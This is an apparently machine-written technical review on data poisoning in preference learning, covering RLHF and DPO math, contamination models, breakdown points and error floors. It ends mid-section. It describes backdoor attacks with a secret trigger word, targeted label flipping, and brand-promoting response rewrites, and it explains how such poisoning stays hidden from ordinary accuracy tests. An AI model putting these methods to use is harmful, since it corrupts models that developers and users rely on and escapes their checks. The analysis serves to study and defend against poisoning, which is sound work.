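# Does Scaling Dilute or Preserve Adversarial Contamination in Preference Learning?

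## Preference data, poisoned pairs and what scale means

Preference learning is the stage of training in which a language model learns which of its possible answers people prefer. After pretraining, in which it learns to predict text, a model will continue a prompt in almost any style found on the web. For preference learning, developers give it preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two responses and a label marking the preferred one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) places this stage between fine-tuning on written example answers and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

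The labels come from contractors, crowdworkers, ordinary users and, increasingly, other AI systems. An attacker may therefore control some of them and use them to deliberately corrupt the training data, which is called data poisoning. Preference datasets and language models have both grown enormously. Whether that growth weakens or strengthens a poisoning attack depends a good deal on what is growing and on what the attacker wants.

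### How a preference pair comes about

The classic procedure for collecting preference data comes from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that follows instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors, showed them prompts and asked them to rank between four and nine responses to each. The training set for this step covered about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so one dishonest ranking of nine responses can put 36 bad pairs into the data, all about the same prompt.

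Developers have many other ways to get pairs. Lambert describes chat windows that offer two answers side by side and graded scales running from "A is much better" to "B is much better", which developers usually reduce to a binary label before training. Some pairs need no human, because a stronger model can act as the judge or a program can mark the correct solution to a mathematics problem as chosen and a wrong one as rejected. "Chosen" means only that a response is better than the other one in its pair, and both may be poor.

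Honest raters also disagree. In Ouyang and colleagues' study, contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so even a dataset that no attacker has touched contains many labels that another careful rater would have reversed. This makes poisoned labels harder to spot.

### From labels to a reward model

To fit a model to such labels, developers assume that every response has a hidden score, its reward, and that a wider gap in reward makes the preference more dependable. The Bradley–Terry model turns this into a formula. For a prompt x and two responses a and b,

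P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With a reward gap of 0, either response is equally likely to be preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Adding ten points to every reward doesn't change these probabilities, because they depend only on the gap. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the formula as a local approximation to a complicated feedback process, without implying that human values are a single number.

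A reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs one score. Training adjusts it until the observed labels become as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average, over all pairs, of

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

This is ordinary logistic regression on reward differences. Suppose the reward model already scores the better response 3 points above the worse one. An honest label then gives a loss of about 0.05, and the slope of the loss with respect to the gap, also about 0.05 in size, determines how strongly training widens the gap. Flipping the label raises the loss to about 3.05 and the size of the slope to about 0.95, and training now narrows the gap. The flipped pair therefore has about twenty times the effect of an honest one, and about twenty honest pairs of the same kind will cancel it. The size of the slope can never exceed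 1, however absurd the label.

### From rewards to behaviour

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model then takes over the raters' job. The language model, called the policy in this setting, writes answers; the reward model scores them; and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The quantity to maximise is

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here E is the average over prompts x and over answers y that the policy π writes, π₀ is the model before this stage, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The number β sets how heavily the policy is penalised for drifting from π₀. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that this penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. Ouyang and colleagues maximised the objective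 with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

For an attack through this pipeline to succeed, the poisoned pairs must corrupt the reward model, and the policy must then produce the answers that the corrupted reward model overrates. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, found the reward model rather easy to corrupt and the policy much harder.

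Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution: the best policy takes the probability π₀(y|x) of each response, multiplies it by e^(r(x, y)/β), and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + a term that depends only on the prompt.

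Both responses in a pair share the prompt, so the last term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains goes straight into the Bradley–Terry loss. With a the chosen response and b the rejected one,

loss = −log σ(β log[π(a|x) / π₀(a|x)] − β log[π(b|x) / π₀(b|x)]).

Each DPO training step widens the gap in log-probability between the chosen and the rejected response, giving more weight to pairs that the model ranks contrary to their labels. This weighting helps with difficult pairs that are labeled honestly, but it also applies to flipped pairs, and DPO trains the policy directly on the labels, without a separate reward model. *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) reports that poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough to make DPO-trained models behave harmfully, while backdoor attacks on PPO-based methods required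 at least 4%.

### What an attacker can change

In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) consider an attacker who can flip a limited number of preference labels but cannot change the responses. The attacker might control fake accounts, bribe annotators or plant malware on a rater's device. They point out that manual screening cannot reliably find the flipped labels, because a preference has no true answer to check it against and a label that looks flipped may only reflect a rater's unusual taste.

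Attackers can also poison the responses. Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *POISONBENCH*, a benchmark for preference poisoning, had a commercial language model lightly rewrite chosen responses to mention a brand, such as Tesla, or a politician. They left the labels unchanged, so the harm came from the new text. Attackers can poison prompts too. In Rando and Tramèr's attack, an annotator writes a harmful request, adds the secret word "SUDO" at the end, and marks the more harmful of the two responses as the better one.

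The effect of bad pairs also depends on whether they replace honest ones or are added to them. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) distinguishes between these two attacks, label flipping and data injection. A flip takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so 100 flips move the margin by 200. Injecting 100 new pairs moves it by 100 and leaves every honest pair in place. But an attacker who injects pairs can choose what they are about, while one who flips labels is limited to the existing comparisons.

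Random labelling mistakes mostly blur the differences in reward, while a targeted attack can steer training toward a particular result. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) describes an attacker who picks which labels to flip, up to a set limit, so that their combined effect produces a policy of the attacker's choosing. A hundred chosen flips can therefore have a larger effect than a hundred accidental ones, and experiments with random label noise may understate the danger.

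### Ordinary inputs and triggered inputs

An untargeted attack is meant to make the model worse at ordinary tasks. The attacker might flip labels throughout the dataset to make the model less helpful or less truthful with everyone. A backdoor is behaviour, planted by poisoned data, that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as "SUDO". The attacker wants the model to behave well on all other inputs so that nobody investigates.

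Attack success and stealth require different measurements. Fu and colleagues compare each poisoned model with an otherwise identically trained clean model, once with the trigger in the prompt to measure attack success and once without it to measure stealth. In Rando and Tramèr's experiments, poisoning 212 pairs, about 0.5% of the data, reduced the reward model's accuracy at distinguishing safe and harmful responses from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present. Accuracy on ordinary prompts held up even with 10% of the data poisoned, so a developer who tested only those prompts would not have noticed the attack.

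Real attacks do not always fit these categories. Wu and colleagues study attackers who want to promote or demote particular outcomes, a specific aim that needs no trigger. A trigger can also be broader than a fixed phrase. *GREAT* (2025) builds backdoors around emotional cues in the prompt and tests whether they also activate on triggers absent from the poisoned data. Ordinary users will set off a broader trigger by accident more often.

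### A fixed fraction or a fixed count

If an attacker controls k of the n pairs in a dataset, their share is ε = k/n. When n grows, k and ε cannot both stay constant. An attacker with a fixed 1% share controls 100 pairs in a dataset of 10,000 and 10,000 pairs in a dataset of a million. If the attacker instead controls a fixed 250 pairs, their share falls from 2.5% to 0.025% as the dataset grows by the same amount.

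| Pairs in the dataset (n) | Attacker holds 1% | Attacker holds 250 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 pairs | 2.5% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 pairs | 0.25% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 pairs | 0.025% |

A toy dataset shows why it matters whether an attacker controls a fixed share or a fixed number of pairs. Suppose every pair compares the same two responses, A and B, and honest raters choose A 73.1% of the time. An attacker who always votes for B and controls 1% of the pairs lowers A's share to 72.4%, whatever the dataset's size. More data makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct this error. Robust statistics, the study of estimation from partly corrupted data, calls the remaining error an error floor. If the attacker instead controls 250 pairs, A's share falls to 71.3% in a dataset of 10,000 pairs but stays at about 73.1% in a dataset of a million.

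Which case is realistic depends on who the attacker is. Fake accounts and bribes cost money, and the limits that Wu and colleagues describe are on the number of poisoned pairs. But if one of 40 contractors is dishonest and the work is evenly shared, that contractor supplies 2.5% of the labels however long the project runs. A flawed AI judge similarly keeps mislabelling the same share of whatever it is given. A company that enlarges its dataset by asking the same sources for more may therefore increase the number of poisoned labels in proportion.

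### More data or a larger model

Larger models are often trained on more data, which makes the effects of model size and data hard to tell apart. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens (word fragments) of text per parameter, the usual ratio for making efficient use of computing power. The largest model was therefore trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. To separate the two effects, they also trained the smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text.

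In preference learning, the policy and the reward model need not be the same size. Ouyang and colleagues trained policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters but used 6-billion-parameter reward models for all of them, partly because training at 175 billion could be unstable. In that setup, using a larger policy does not enlarge the reward model, which is the part of the system that learns from the labels. Under DPO, one network both learns from the labels and serves as the policy. Increasing model size can therefore have different implications for poisoning in the two pipelines, even with identical data.

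### Two intuitions

The case for dilution is that training minimises an average over all pairs and each pair has a bounded influence, so if honest pairs multiply while poisoned ones do not, the honest pairs should dominate the average. Theory supports this in at least one setting. Yang and colleagues, in their paper on attacks, cite a 2025 result by Nika and others showing that the number of pairs an attacker must inject to mislead the learner grows linearly with the original dataset. But the argument for dilution assumes that honest pairs cover the inputs the attacker targets. If no honest annotator ever types the trigger, the poisoned share of the pairs containing it (the local fraction) is 100% however large the dataset, and honest pairs can counter the poison only through generalisation from similar inputs. Souly and colleagues found, in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, that the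 number of poisoned examples a backdoor needs stays nearly constant as clean data grow.

The opposite intuition is that larger models are more vulnerable because they learn more from each example, and the training loss does not distinguish malicious examples from rare but legitimate ones. A few hundred poisoned pairs that barely affect a small model might be enough to corrupt a large one. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on slightly poisoned data and found that the larger ones generally learned harmful behaviour faster. However, they used example answers rather than preference pairs, and one model family, Gemma 2, seemed to show the opposite trend. One plausible reason for exceptions is that models that learn quickly from bad examples also learn quickly from good ones, and may get better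 at recognising which requests they should refuse. Fu and colleagues, who did use preference pairs, tested 22 models and found that the effect of size differed between model families.

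## Contamination models, breakdown points and the error floor

Robust statistics answers much of the argument about dilution, at least for attacks on ordinary inputs. The answer depends on what the attacker may do to the data, which statisticians specify in a contamination model. Three such models matter most for preference data, and the same contaminated fraction ε does very different amounts of damage under each.

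### What the attacker may do

In random label flipping, every rater has an honest preference, but each label has the same fixed chance of being reversed, independently of the others. This can happen without an attacker, since careless clicking produces roughly the same pattern.

Under Huber contamination, which the statistician Peter Huber proposed in 1964, each data point comes from the clean distribution P with probability 1 − ε and from another distribution Q with probability ε. The learner therefore sees draws from the mixture

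(1 − ε)P + εQ.

The attacker can choose any Q, but must do so without seeing the honest data and cannot remove any of it. Someone who runs fake accounts on a public voting site is in about this position. *Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints* (2023) points out that the number of bad points is random, with expected value εn. With 100 votes and ε = 5%, the attacker will usually control between one and nine.

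Strong contamination gives the attacker more power. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) defines it as a model in which the attacker inspects n clean points and replaces up to εn of them with arbitrary points. An insider with write access to the label database could do this.

These models range from weak to strong. Flipping labels at random with probability ρ is Huber contamination with ε = ρ and Q fixed as the distribution of honest votes with their labels reversed, so a Huber attacker can do at least as much harm as random flips at the same rate. A strong attacker can imitate a Huber attacker by discarding random points and drawing their replacements from Q. Diakonikolas and Kane also describe an attacker of intermediate power, who may shift the clean distribution by up to ε in total variation distance. That distance is the largest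 difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For two coins, it is the difference in their chances of heads. This attacker can remove honest points as well as add bad ones, but must choose the shift before seeing the sample.

Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, proved that a learner can convert any method that withstands an attacker who cannot see the sample into one that withstands the corresponding attacker who can. The learner collects more data, by a factor polynomial in the original sample size, and runs the old method on a random subsample. The extra data are sometimes unavoidable. When the task is to estimate how many of m possible values a uniform distribution takes, about √m samples are enough against an attacker who deletes points without seeing the sample, but the learner needs about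 m against one who sees it first. Still, Blanc and Valiant conclude that keeping a dataset private adds little robustness, which is discouraging for developers who hope that secrecy will protect their preference data.

Blanc and Valiant's result compares attackers who may make the same kinds of change, so adding votes and replacing them may still differ in effect. In *Sequential Manipulation against Rank Aggregation*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2024) regard adding as the more realistic threat because nobody can alter a ballot once it has been cast. Blanc and Valiant's framework also includes an attacker who can change a fraction ε of the labels but none of the inputs, like the label flipper that Wu and colleagues study.

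### Breakdown points

The breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest fraction of contaminated data that can make the estimate arbitrarily bad. Frank Hampel introduced the idea in the late 1960s. In 1983, David Donoho and Peter Huber defined it for finite datasets as the smallest fraction k/n for which replacing k of the n points with arbitrary values can move the estimate arbitrarily far.

If an attacker changes one of 101 measurements near 5 to a million, the mean jumps to about 9,900, and a larger number would push it further. The mean's breakdown point, the smallest fraction of the data an attacker must replace to move the estimate arbitrarily far, is therefore 1/n. The median hardly moves, because changing one measurement can at most shift it to a neighbouring value. To move the median to a million, the attacker has to replace 51 of the 101 measurements. This fraction stays near one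 half as the dataset grows, so the number of points the attacker needs grows in proportion. Adding clean data therefore protects the median against a fixed number of outliers, but it doesn't protect the mean, because the attacker can make a single outlier large enough to offset the added data.

An estimator with a high breakdown point can still be inaccurate when contamination is below that point. For n measurements that follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (Kamath, 2024) gives the median's error as on the order of 1/√n + ε. The 1/√n term is ordinary sampling error, and Kamath attributes the ε term to contamination. If a Huber attacker with ε = 10% puts every bad point far to the right, the median is about 0.14 standard deviations too high, whether there are a thousand points or a billion.

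Unlike measurements, votes are either 0 or 1. Changing one of n votes moves A's share by at most 1/n, and the share always stays between 0 and 1, so corrupted votes cannot make the error arbitrarily large. For preferences, it is more useful to define breakdown as a change in the answer, such as a reversed majority.

### A response that wins 60% of the time

Suppose that every pair compares the same two responses and honest raters choose A with probability 0.6. A strong attacker changes a fraction ε of the n votes from A to B, so A's share falls to 0.6 − ε. It reaches one half at ε = 0.10, beyond which the majority reverses. A Huber attacker can only mix in votes for B, so A's share falls to 0.6(1 − ε) and reaches one half at ε = 1/6, or about 17%. Neither threshold depends on n, so the strong attacker needs to change 100 votes out of a thousand or 100,000 out of a million.

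Random flips are much weaker. If 20% of labels flip at random, A's expected share is

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56,

so twice the fraction that lets a strong attacker reverse the result costs A only four percentage points. No flip rate ρ below one half can reverse the majority, since A's lead over 50% merely shrinks by the factor 1 − 2ρ. An analyst who knows the rate can also undo the damage: (0.56 − 0.2) / (1 − 2 × 0.2) = 0.6. Suh, Tan and Zhao (2016), in *Adversarial Top-K Ranking*, use this correction for a crowd in which a known share of voters reverse the Bradley–Terry probabilities. They show that the number of comparisons needed to find the best items grows as 1/(1 − 2ρ)², which means about 2.8 times as many at a 20% flip rate and 25 times as many at 40%. If the rate is unknown, they first estimate it from the data, and their guarantee then calls for more comparisons still. They leave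 open whether any method could avoid that extra cost.

More data removes random noise, but the correction works only because the analyst knows how the bad votes behave. An attacker who suspects that someone will apply the correction can vote differently.

With few votes, sampling error can hide the attack. A strong attacker with ε = 0.05 moves the expected share from 0.60 to 0.55, while honest sampling has a standard error of √(0.24/n). At n = 24 the standard error is 0.10, twice the attacker's bias, and the two are equal near n = 96. At n = 9,600 the standard error is only 0.005, so an analyst who ignores possible attacks will report a 95% confidence interval of about 0.54 to 0.56, which excludes the true share of 0.60.

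The contamination fraction ε needed to reverse a preference depends heavily on how close the true preference is to an even split. If A truly wins with probability p, the strong attacker needs ε = p − 1/2 and the Huber attacker needs ε = 1 − 1/(2p).

| True chance that A wins | Strong attacker reverses at | Huber attacker reverses at |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 1% | 2% |
| 0.55 | 5% | 9% |
| 0.60 | 10% | 17% |
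| 0.73 (reward gap of 1) | 23% | 32% |
| 0.95 (reward gap of 3) | 45% | 47% |

An attacker with 2% of the votes can thus reverse many near-ties without changing any clear preference. Honest raters also disagree most on near-ties, so the reversed majorities will look natural.

### Why no method gets below the floor

This arithmetic assumes that the analyst simply counts votes. A more sophisticated method could not defeat the attack either, as a short argument from two hypothetical worlds shows.

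Under Huber contamination, two different true win rates can produce the same distribution of votes. If A wins 60% of honest comparisons and an attacker with ε = 5% always votes for B, A's expected share of the votes is 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57. If A wins only 54.74% of honest comparisons and the attacker always votes for A, the share is 0.95 × 0.5474 + 0.05, which is also 0.57. Any method will therefore give the same estimate on average in both cases, however many votes it uses. The true win rates differ by 0.053, so that average must be off by at least 0.026 in at least one case.

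The same argument works for any kind of data. Take two clean distributions P₁ and P₂ and look for contaminations Q₁ and Q₂ that satisfy

(1 − ε)P₁ + εQ₁ = (1 − ε)P₂ + εQ₂.

Wherever P₂ puts more probability than P₁, the attacker in the P₁ world has to supply the difference, and wherever P₁ puts more, the attacker in the P₂ world has to. Each attacker's bill comes to (1 − ε) times the total variation distance between P₁ and P₂. Each has ε of probability to spend. The disguise is therefore affordable whenever

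TV(P₁, P₂) ≤ ε / (1 − ε),

and if there is money left over, both attackers spend it on the same thing.

For ε = 1/6 the right-hand side equals 0.2, which is the distance between a response that wins 60% of the time and one that wins 40%. At that level of contamination, no method can tell which of the two responses people prefer. A strong attacker needs only ε = 0.10, because it can shift either of two clean distributions by ε toward the other and so make distributions up to 2ε apart indistinguishable. Vote counting fails at these same thresholds, so no method can tolerate more contamination than vote counting does.

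Statisticians call an estimator consistent if its error goes to zero as the data grow without limit. Diakonikolas and Kane use the two-world argument to show that no consistent estimator exists when ε stays constant, even for the mean of a bell curve. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), an overview of open problems, calls Huber's model "quite pessimistic" for this reason. The model is too pessimistic if the attacker can cast only a fixed number of votes, because ε then shrinks as the data grow.

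The argument requires that the attacker can choose Q freely. Random flips at a known rate leave no error floor because P then determines Q, so two different clean distributions produce two different mixtures.

### The minimax rate and the crossover

A minimax rate gives the smallest worst-case error that any method can guarantee. Chen, Gao and Ren (2015), in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model*, worked it out for several problems. The simplest is to estimate the mean of a bell-shaped cloud of points in d dimensions, with variance 1 in every direction. They proved that the best achievable squared error is of the order of whichever is larger, d/n or ε². In terms of plain distance, and ignoring constants, the error is

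√(d/n) + ε.

They also proved a lower bound that applies far beyond this problem. No method can guarantee an error of smaller order than the error it would make on clean data, or than the largest parameter gap between any two clean distributions within total variation ε/(1 − ε) of each other.

The sampling term √(d/n) shrinks with more data, while the contamination term stays put if the attacker holds a fixed fraction. They are equal at

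n ≈ d/ε².

With d = 1,000 and ε = 1%, the crossover occurs at 10 million data points. The next table compares an attacker who controls a fixed fraction of the data with one who controls 100 points regardless of the dataset's size.

| Data points (n) | Error without an attack | Error with 1% poisoned | Error with 100 points poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.316 | 0.326 | 0.326 |
| 100,000 | 0.100 | 0.110 | 0.101 |
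| 1,000,000 | 0.032 | 0.042 | 0.032 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.003 | 0.013 | 0.003 |

Between 10,000 and a million points, the error under a constant 1% attack falls almost eightfold, compared with tenfold on clean data. A team that plotted its error against dataset size would see this decline and might well conclude that the honest data were diluting the attack, although the attack's contribution to the error had not changed. The curve flattens only near the crossover, which may lie beyond any dataset the team will ever collect. To detect the floor earlier, the team would have to train on a clean dataset of the same size and compare the errors. At 10,000 points, the attack would add only 0.010 to a clean-data error of 0.316.

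The sampling error of 0.316 is spread over a thousand directions, about 0.01 in each, but an attacker can put the whole bias of 0.01 into one direction. Along that direction, bias and noise are already equal at n = 1/ε², or 10,000 points. A poisoned preference for one brand could therefore be obvious when measured directly but not show up in an overall accuracy score.

It is unclear what d should be for a language model. If it were the parameter count, a model with a billion parameters and 1% poisoned data would reach the crossover only at 10 trillion pairs, but a network's parameters do not act like independent coordinates of a mean. The formula is more useful as a warning that the error floor can stay hidden even in very large datasets than for predicting where it will appear.

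If an attacker's poison count k is fixed, the contamination term is k/n, which shrinks faster than the sampling term as n grows. Chen and colleagues note that up to about √(nd) outliers leave the clean-data rate unchanged, which is 100,000 outliers in the example with 10 million points and d = 1,000. They also show that in most of their problems the best method is consistent as long as the number of outliers grows more slowly than n. This is the strongest theoretical support for dilution, but it applies only to average behaviour, because a backdoor's success depends on the local fraction.

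The size of the floor also depends on what the analyst can assume about the clean data. Diakonikolas and Kane report a floor of order ε if the clean data are normally distributed, but of order √ε if the analyst knows only that their variance is bounded. At ε = 1%, the floor rises from 0.01 to 0.1. It is higher because data with bounded variance can still have heavy tails, where rare extreme values affect the mean, and an attacker can add fake extreme values or delete real ones. If the number of contaminated points k stays fixed as the sample size n grows, this larger floor falls as √(k/n). That is no faster than sampling error, so the error from contamination shrinks but never becomes negligible by comparison.

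### What it takes to reach the rate

Ordinary averaging doesn't achieve these rates, and in high dimensions neither do the obvious fixes. In a cloud with d = 1,000, a typical honest point lies about √1,000 ≈ 32 from the centre. An attacker can put the bad 1% of points at that distance, all in one direction. A filter that discards distant points will keep them because none looks unusual by itself, yet together they shift the average by 0.32, over thirty times the theoretical floor.

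Taking the median of each coordinate separately doesn't solve the problem either. Chen and colleagues show that its worst-case error has a floor of order ε√d, also 0.32 here, even though its breakdown point is high. Contamination that can't move the estimate arbitrarily far can therefore still move it a fair distance. They connect breakdown points to error by defining breakdown as a shift of some chosen size δ instead of a shift to infinity. A method that guarantees error δ under contamination ε then has a breakdown point of at least ε for shifts of that size.

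Chen and colleagues analyse Tukey's median, the point that lies deepest in the data from every direction at once. It reaches the optimal rate, but computing it exactly is intractable in even moderate dimensions. Two research groups found efficient alternatives in 2016. Kamath explains that these rely on the fact that outliers that shift the mean appreciably must also increase the variance in the direction of the shift. In the example above, the variance along the attacker's direction rises from 1 to about 11. An algorithm can look for such directions and discard or down-weight the points responsible. The error from contamination is then of order ε√log(1/ε), about 0.02 at ε = 1%, and doesn't grow with the dimension.

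Ordinary reward-model training and DPO include no such step. They minimise an average loss, so they may do considerably worse than the minimax rate, which a careful method could achieve.

### When a ranking breaks

Preference data are often used to rank many items, and researchers have defined breakdown for rankings in more than one way. In *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis*, Goibert, Calauzènes and colleagues (2023) consider voters who each rank all the items. One way to combine their rankings into a consensus is the Kemeny median, the ranking that disagrees with the voters on the fewest pairs of items, on average. Since a ranking can't go to infinity, the paper defines breakdown by the amount of contamination needed to reverse a given share of the item pairs in the consensus. It measures contamination in total variation, so the attacker can replace honest rankings as well as add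 to them.

Goibert and colleagues give an example with four items in which contamination of less than 5% changes the order of more than half of the item pairs. They also compare several kinds of voter population. If nearly everyone submits the same ranking, an attacker needs a large share of the votes to alter the consensus. If voters are close to indifferent, a small amount of contamination can completely reverse it. If the votes concentrate on two rankings that differ only in one neighbouring pair, the attacker can decide the order of that pair with few votes but will struggle to change anything else. Goibert and colleagues see the same mechanism in fake reviews, which can reliably lift a product above its closest competitors with little effort. They propose allowing ties, so that the consensus groups similar items together instead of putting them in an order that a few votes could reverse.

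These findings carry over to pairwise votes. Goibert, Clémençon and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Depth Functions for Ranking Distributions*, proved that how well a ranking fits the voters, in Kemeny's sense, depends only on the probability that one item beats another, for each pair of items. An attack on preference pairs therefore acts directly on the probabilities that determine the Kemeny median.

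### Bradley–Terry scores under attack

*Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Comparisons in the Presence of Adversarial Corruptions* (Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) uses a stricter definition, under which the data have broken down when the true Bradley–Terry scores are no longer identifiable, meaning that even unlimited votes on every compared pair would not reveal them. The paper represents the data as a graph in which each item is a point and a line joins any two items that raters have compared. Each line records the fraction of votes that one item won against the other. The attacker knows the true scores and the entire graph, and can add, delete or rewrite lines. Rewriting a line replaces the whole fraction, as if the attacker controlled every vote on that pair.

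In one example, five items have scores in the proportions 7, 14, 14, 14 and 21, and raters have compared seven pairs. The attacker wants to promote the first two items and rewrites the three comparisons between them and the other items. All seven comparisons now agree perfectly with scores of 14, 28, 8, 8 and 12, so an auditor would find no inconsistency. The item with the lowest true score now ranks second.

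Agarwal and colleagues prove that the true scores are identifiable if and only if, for every division of the items into two groups, the honestly compared pairs between the groups outnumber the corrupted ones. The overall share of bad data is therefore a poor measure of whether the scores can be recovered. If only a few pairs link two large groups, an attacker can succeed by corrupting just over half of those pairs, which makes this type of attack especially dangerous. In two real datasets, one of GIFs and one of YouTube videos, corrupting a single pair was enough to violate the condition. Comparing more pairs across the weakly linked groups helps, but collecting more votes on the same pairs does not.

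If the compared pairs are chosen at random and are reasonably dense, the condition for identifying the scores simplifies to the attacker corrupting less than a quarter of the lines at each item. Above a quarter, the attacker can make them unidentifiable. Below the threshold, the error has no floor and falls as one over the square root of the number of votes per pair, even though the corrupted share of lines stays constant.

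This result is compatible with the two-world argument because the attackers have different powers. In Agarwal and colleagues' model, most pairs receive only honest votes, and with enough votes their estimated odds become exact. Many of the corrupted pairs can then be detected under the Bradley–Terry model, because the odds of A against B, B against C, and C against A must multiply to one, and a corrupted pair usually breaks that rule somewhere. An attacker who controls 5% of the votes on every pair can shift all the odds slightly toward those implied by a different, perfectly consistent set of scores, so the error floor returns. Dishonest raters are harder to deal with when they receive random assignments, which resembles this second attack, than when a few of them each cover a separate topic, which resembles the first.

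Finding the scores is also harder than showing that the data determine them. The algorithm that Agarwal and colleagues propose searches for inconsistent loops and prunes suspect lines. Even on the densest graphs, it is proven to work only when at most 0.8% of each item's lines are corrupted, far below the theoretical limit of 25%. In tests on 50 artificial items, it withstood much more corruption than the proof covers, while the errors of two standard methods rose steadily with the corruption rate.

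### A logistic fit that collapses to zero

Reward models score responses that nobody has compared before, so they rely on features of the text. In the simplest version, the reward is a weighted sum of features, and fitting it is a logistic regression on the difference between two responses' features. In *The Breakdown Behavior of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator in the Logistic Regression*, Croux, Flandre and Haesbroeck (2002) count the standard fit as broken down if the weights go to infinity, or if they all shrink to zero so the features no longer affect the prediction.

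"The breakdown behavior of the maximum likelihood estimator in the logistic regression model" proved that adding outliers can never send the weights to infinity, contrary to what some earlier authors had believed. But two badly placed outliers per feature can drive all the weights arbitrarily close to zero. With ten features that takes 20 outliers, whether the dataset has a hundred honest observations or a hundred million. The breakdown point therefore falls to zero as the dataset grows, just as it does for the mean.

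For each feature, the construction places two points with opposite labels at the same spot, very far out along that feature's axis. Any sizeable weight yields a confident prediction there, which is badly wrong for one of the two labels. With a weight of 1 and a feature value of 10,000, the wrong label adds a loss of about 10,000. Setting every weight to zero gives a loss of only 0.69 per observation, or about 6,900 for 10,000 honest ones, so the total loss is lower with zero weights. An intercept could cancel the extreme prediction, but only by ruining the fit to the honest points. Croux and colleagues also added one outlier to a real dataset of 39 observations. Moving it far enough in the wrong direction brought the fit's accuracy close to the 50% of a random guess.

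With a bigger honest dataset, the attacker must place the outliers further away but doesn't need more of them. This works only because the attacker can choose extreme feature values. The slope of the loss is bounded, but the gradient for the weights is that slope multiplied by the feature difference, which has no limit in Croux and colleagues' setting. They suggest measuring how far each point lies from the bulk of the data, using a method that outliers cannot distort, and giving distant points no weight. In a simulation with 100 honest observations and 11 such outliers, the reweighted fit stayed nearly unbiased while the ordinary fit failed.

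If the features are bounded, each pair has bounded influence on the estimate, so adding honest data dilutes a fixed number of corrupted pairs. Pure Bradley–Terry ranking meets this condition because each comparison records only which two items were compared and which one won. Accordingly, *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) reports that the same maximum-likelihood method estimates the scores accurately despite a small number of arbitrarily corrupted comparisons.

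## Guarantees for reward models and DPO under corruption

Several groups have proved how fast honest pairs outweigh a fixed number of corrupted ones in reward models and in DPO, and how much reward the trained policy can lose before that happens. Most of their theorems assume that rewards are linear in fixed features, which makes reward modeling and DPO nearly the same problem.

### One regression behind both methods

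Let φ(x, a) be a list of d numbers describing response a to prompt x, such as the last-layer activations of a language model whose weights stay frozen. A linear reward is a weighted sum of these features, r(x, a) = ⟨θ, φ(x, a)⟩, where θ holds the weights. Write z for the difference φ(x, a) − φ(x, b). The Bradley–Terry probability that raters prefer a to b is then

σ(⟨θ, z⟩),

so fitting θ is a logistic regression with z as the input and the label as the outcome.

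DPO has the same formula if the policy is log-linear, meaning that each response's probability is proportional to e^⟨θ, φ(x, a)⟩. The normalising constant cancels when we compare two responses, so the log of the ratio between their probabilities is ⟨θ, z⟩. If the starting model π₀ has weights θ₀, the expression inside the DPO loss becomes ⟨β(θ − θ₀), z⟩, so DPO fits a logistic regression with weights β(θ − θ₀). *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) uses this reduction to analyse RLHF and DPO together.

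The measure that ultimately matters is the policy's shortfall, which is how much less true reward it earns than a good target policy. If the features have length at most 1 and the fitted weights are a distance e from the true ones, the estimate of any policy's average reward is off by at most e. A developer who picks the policy with the highest estimated reward therefore loses at most 2e, since the estimate may be too high by e for that policy and too low by e for the truly best one.

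A real reward model also changes its features during training, so these theorems describe it only loosely.

### How far bad labels move the fit

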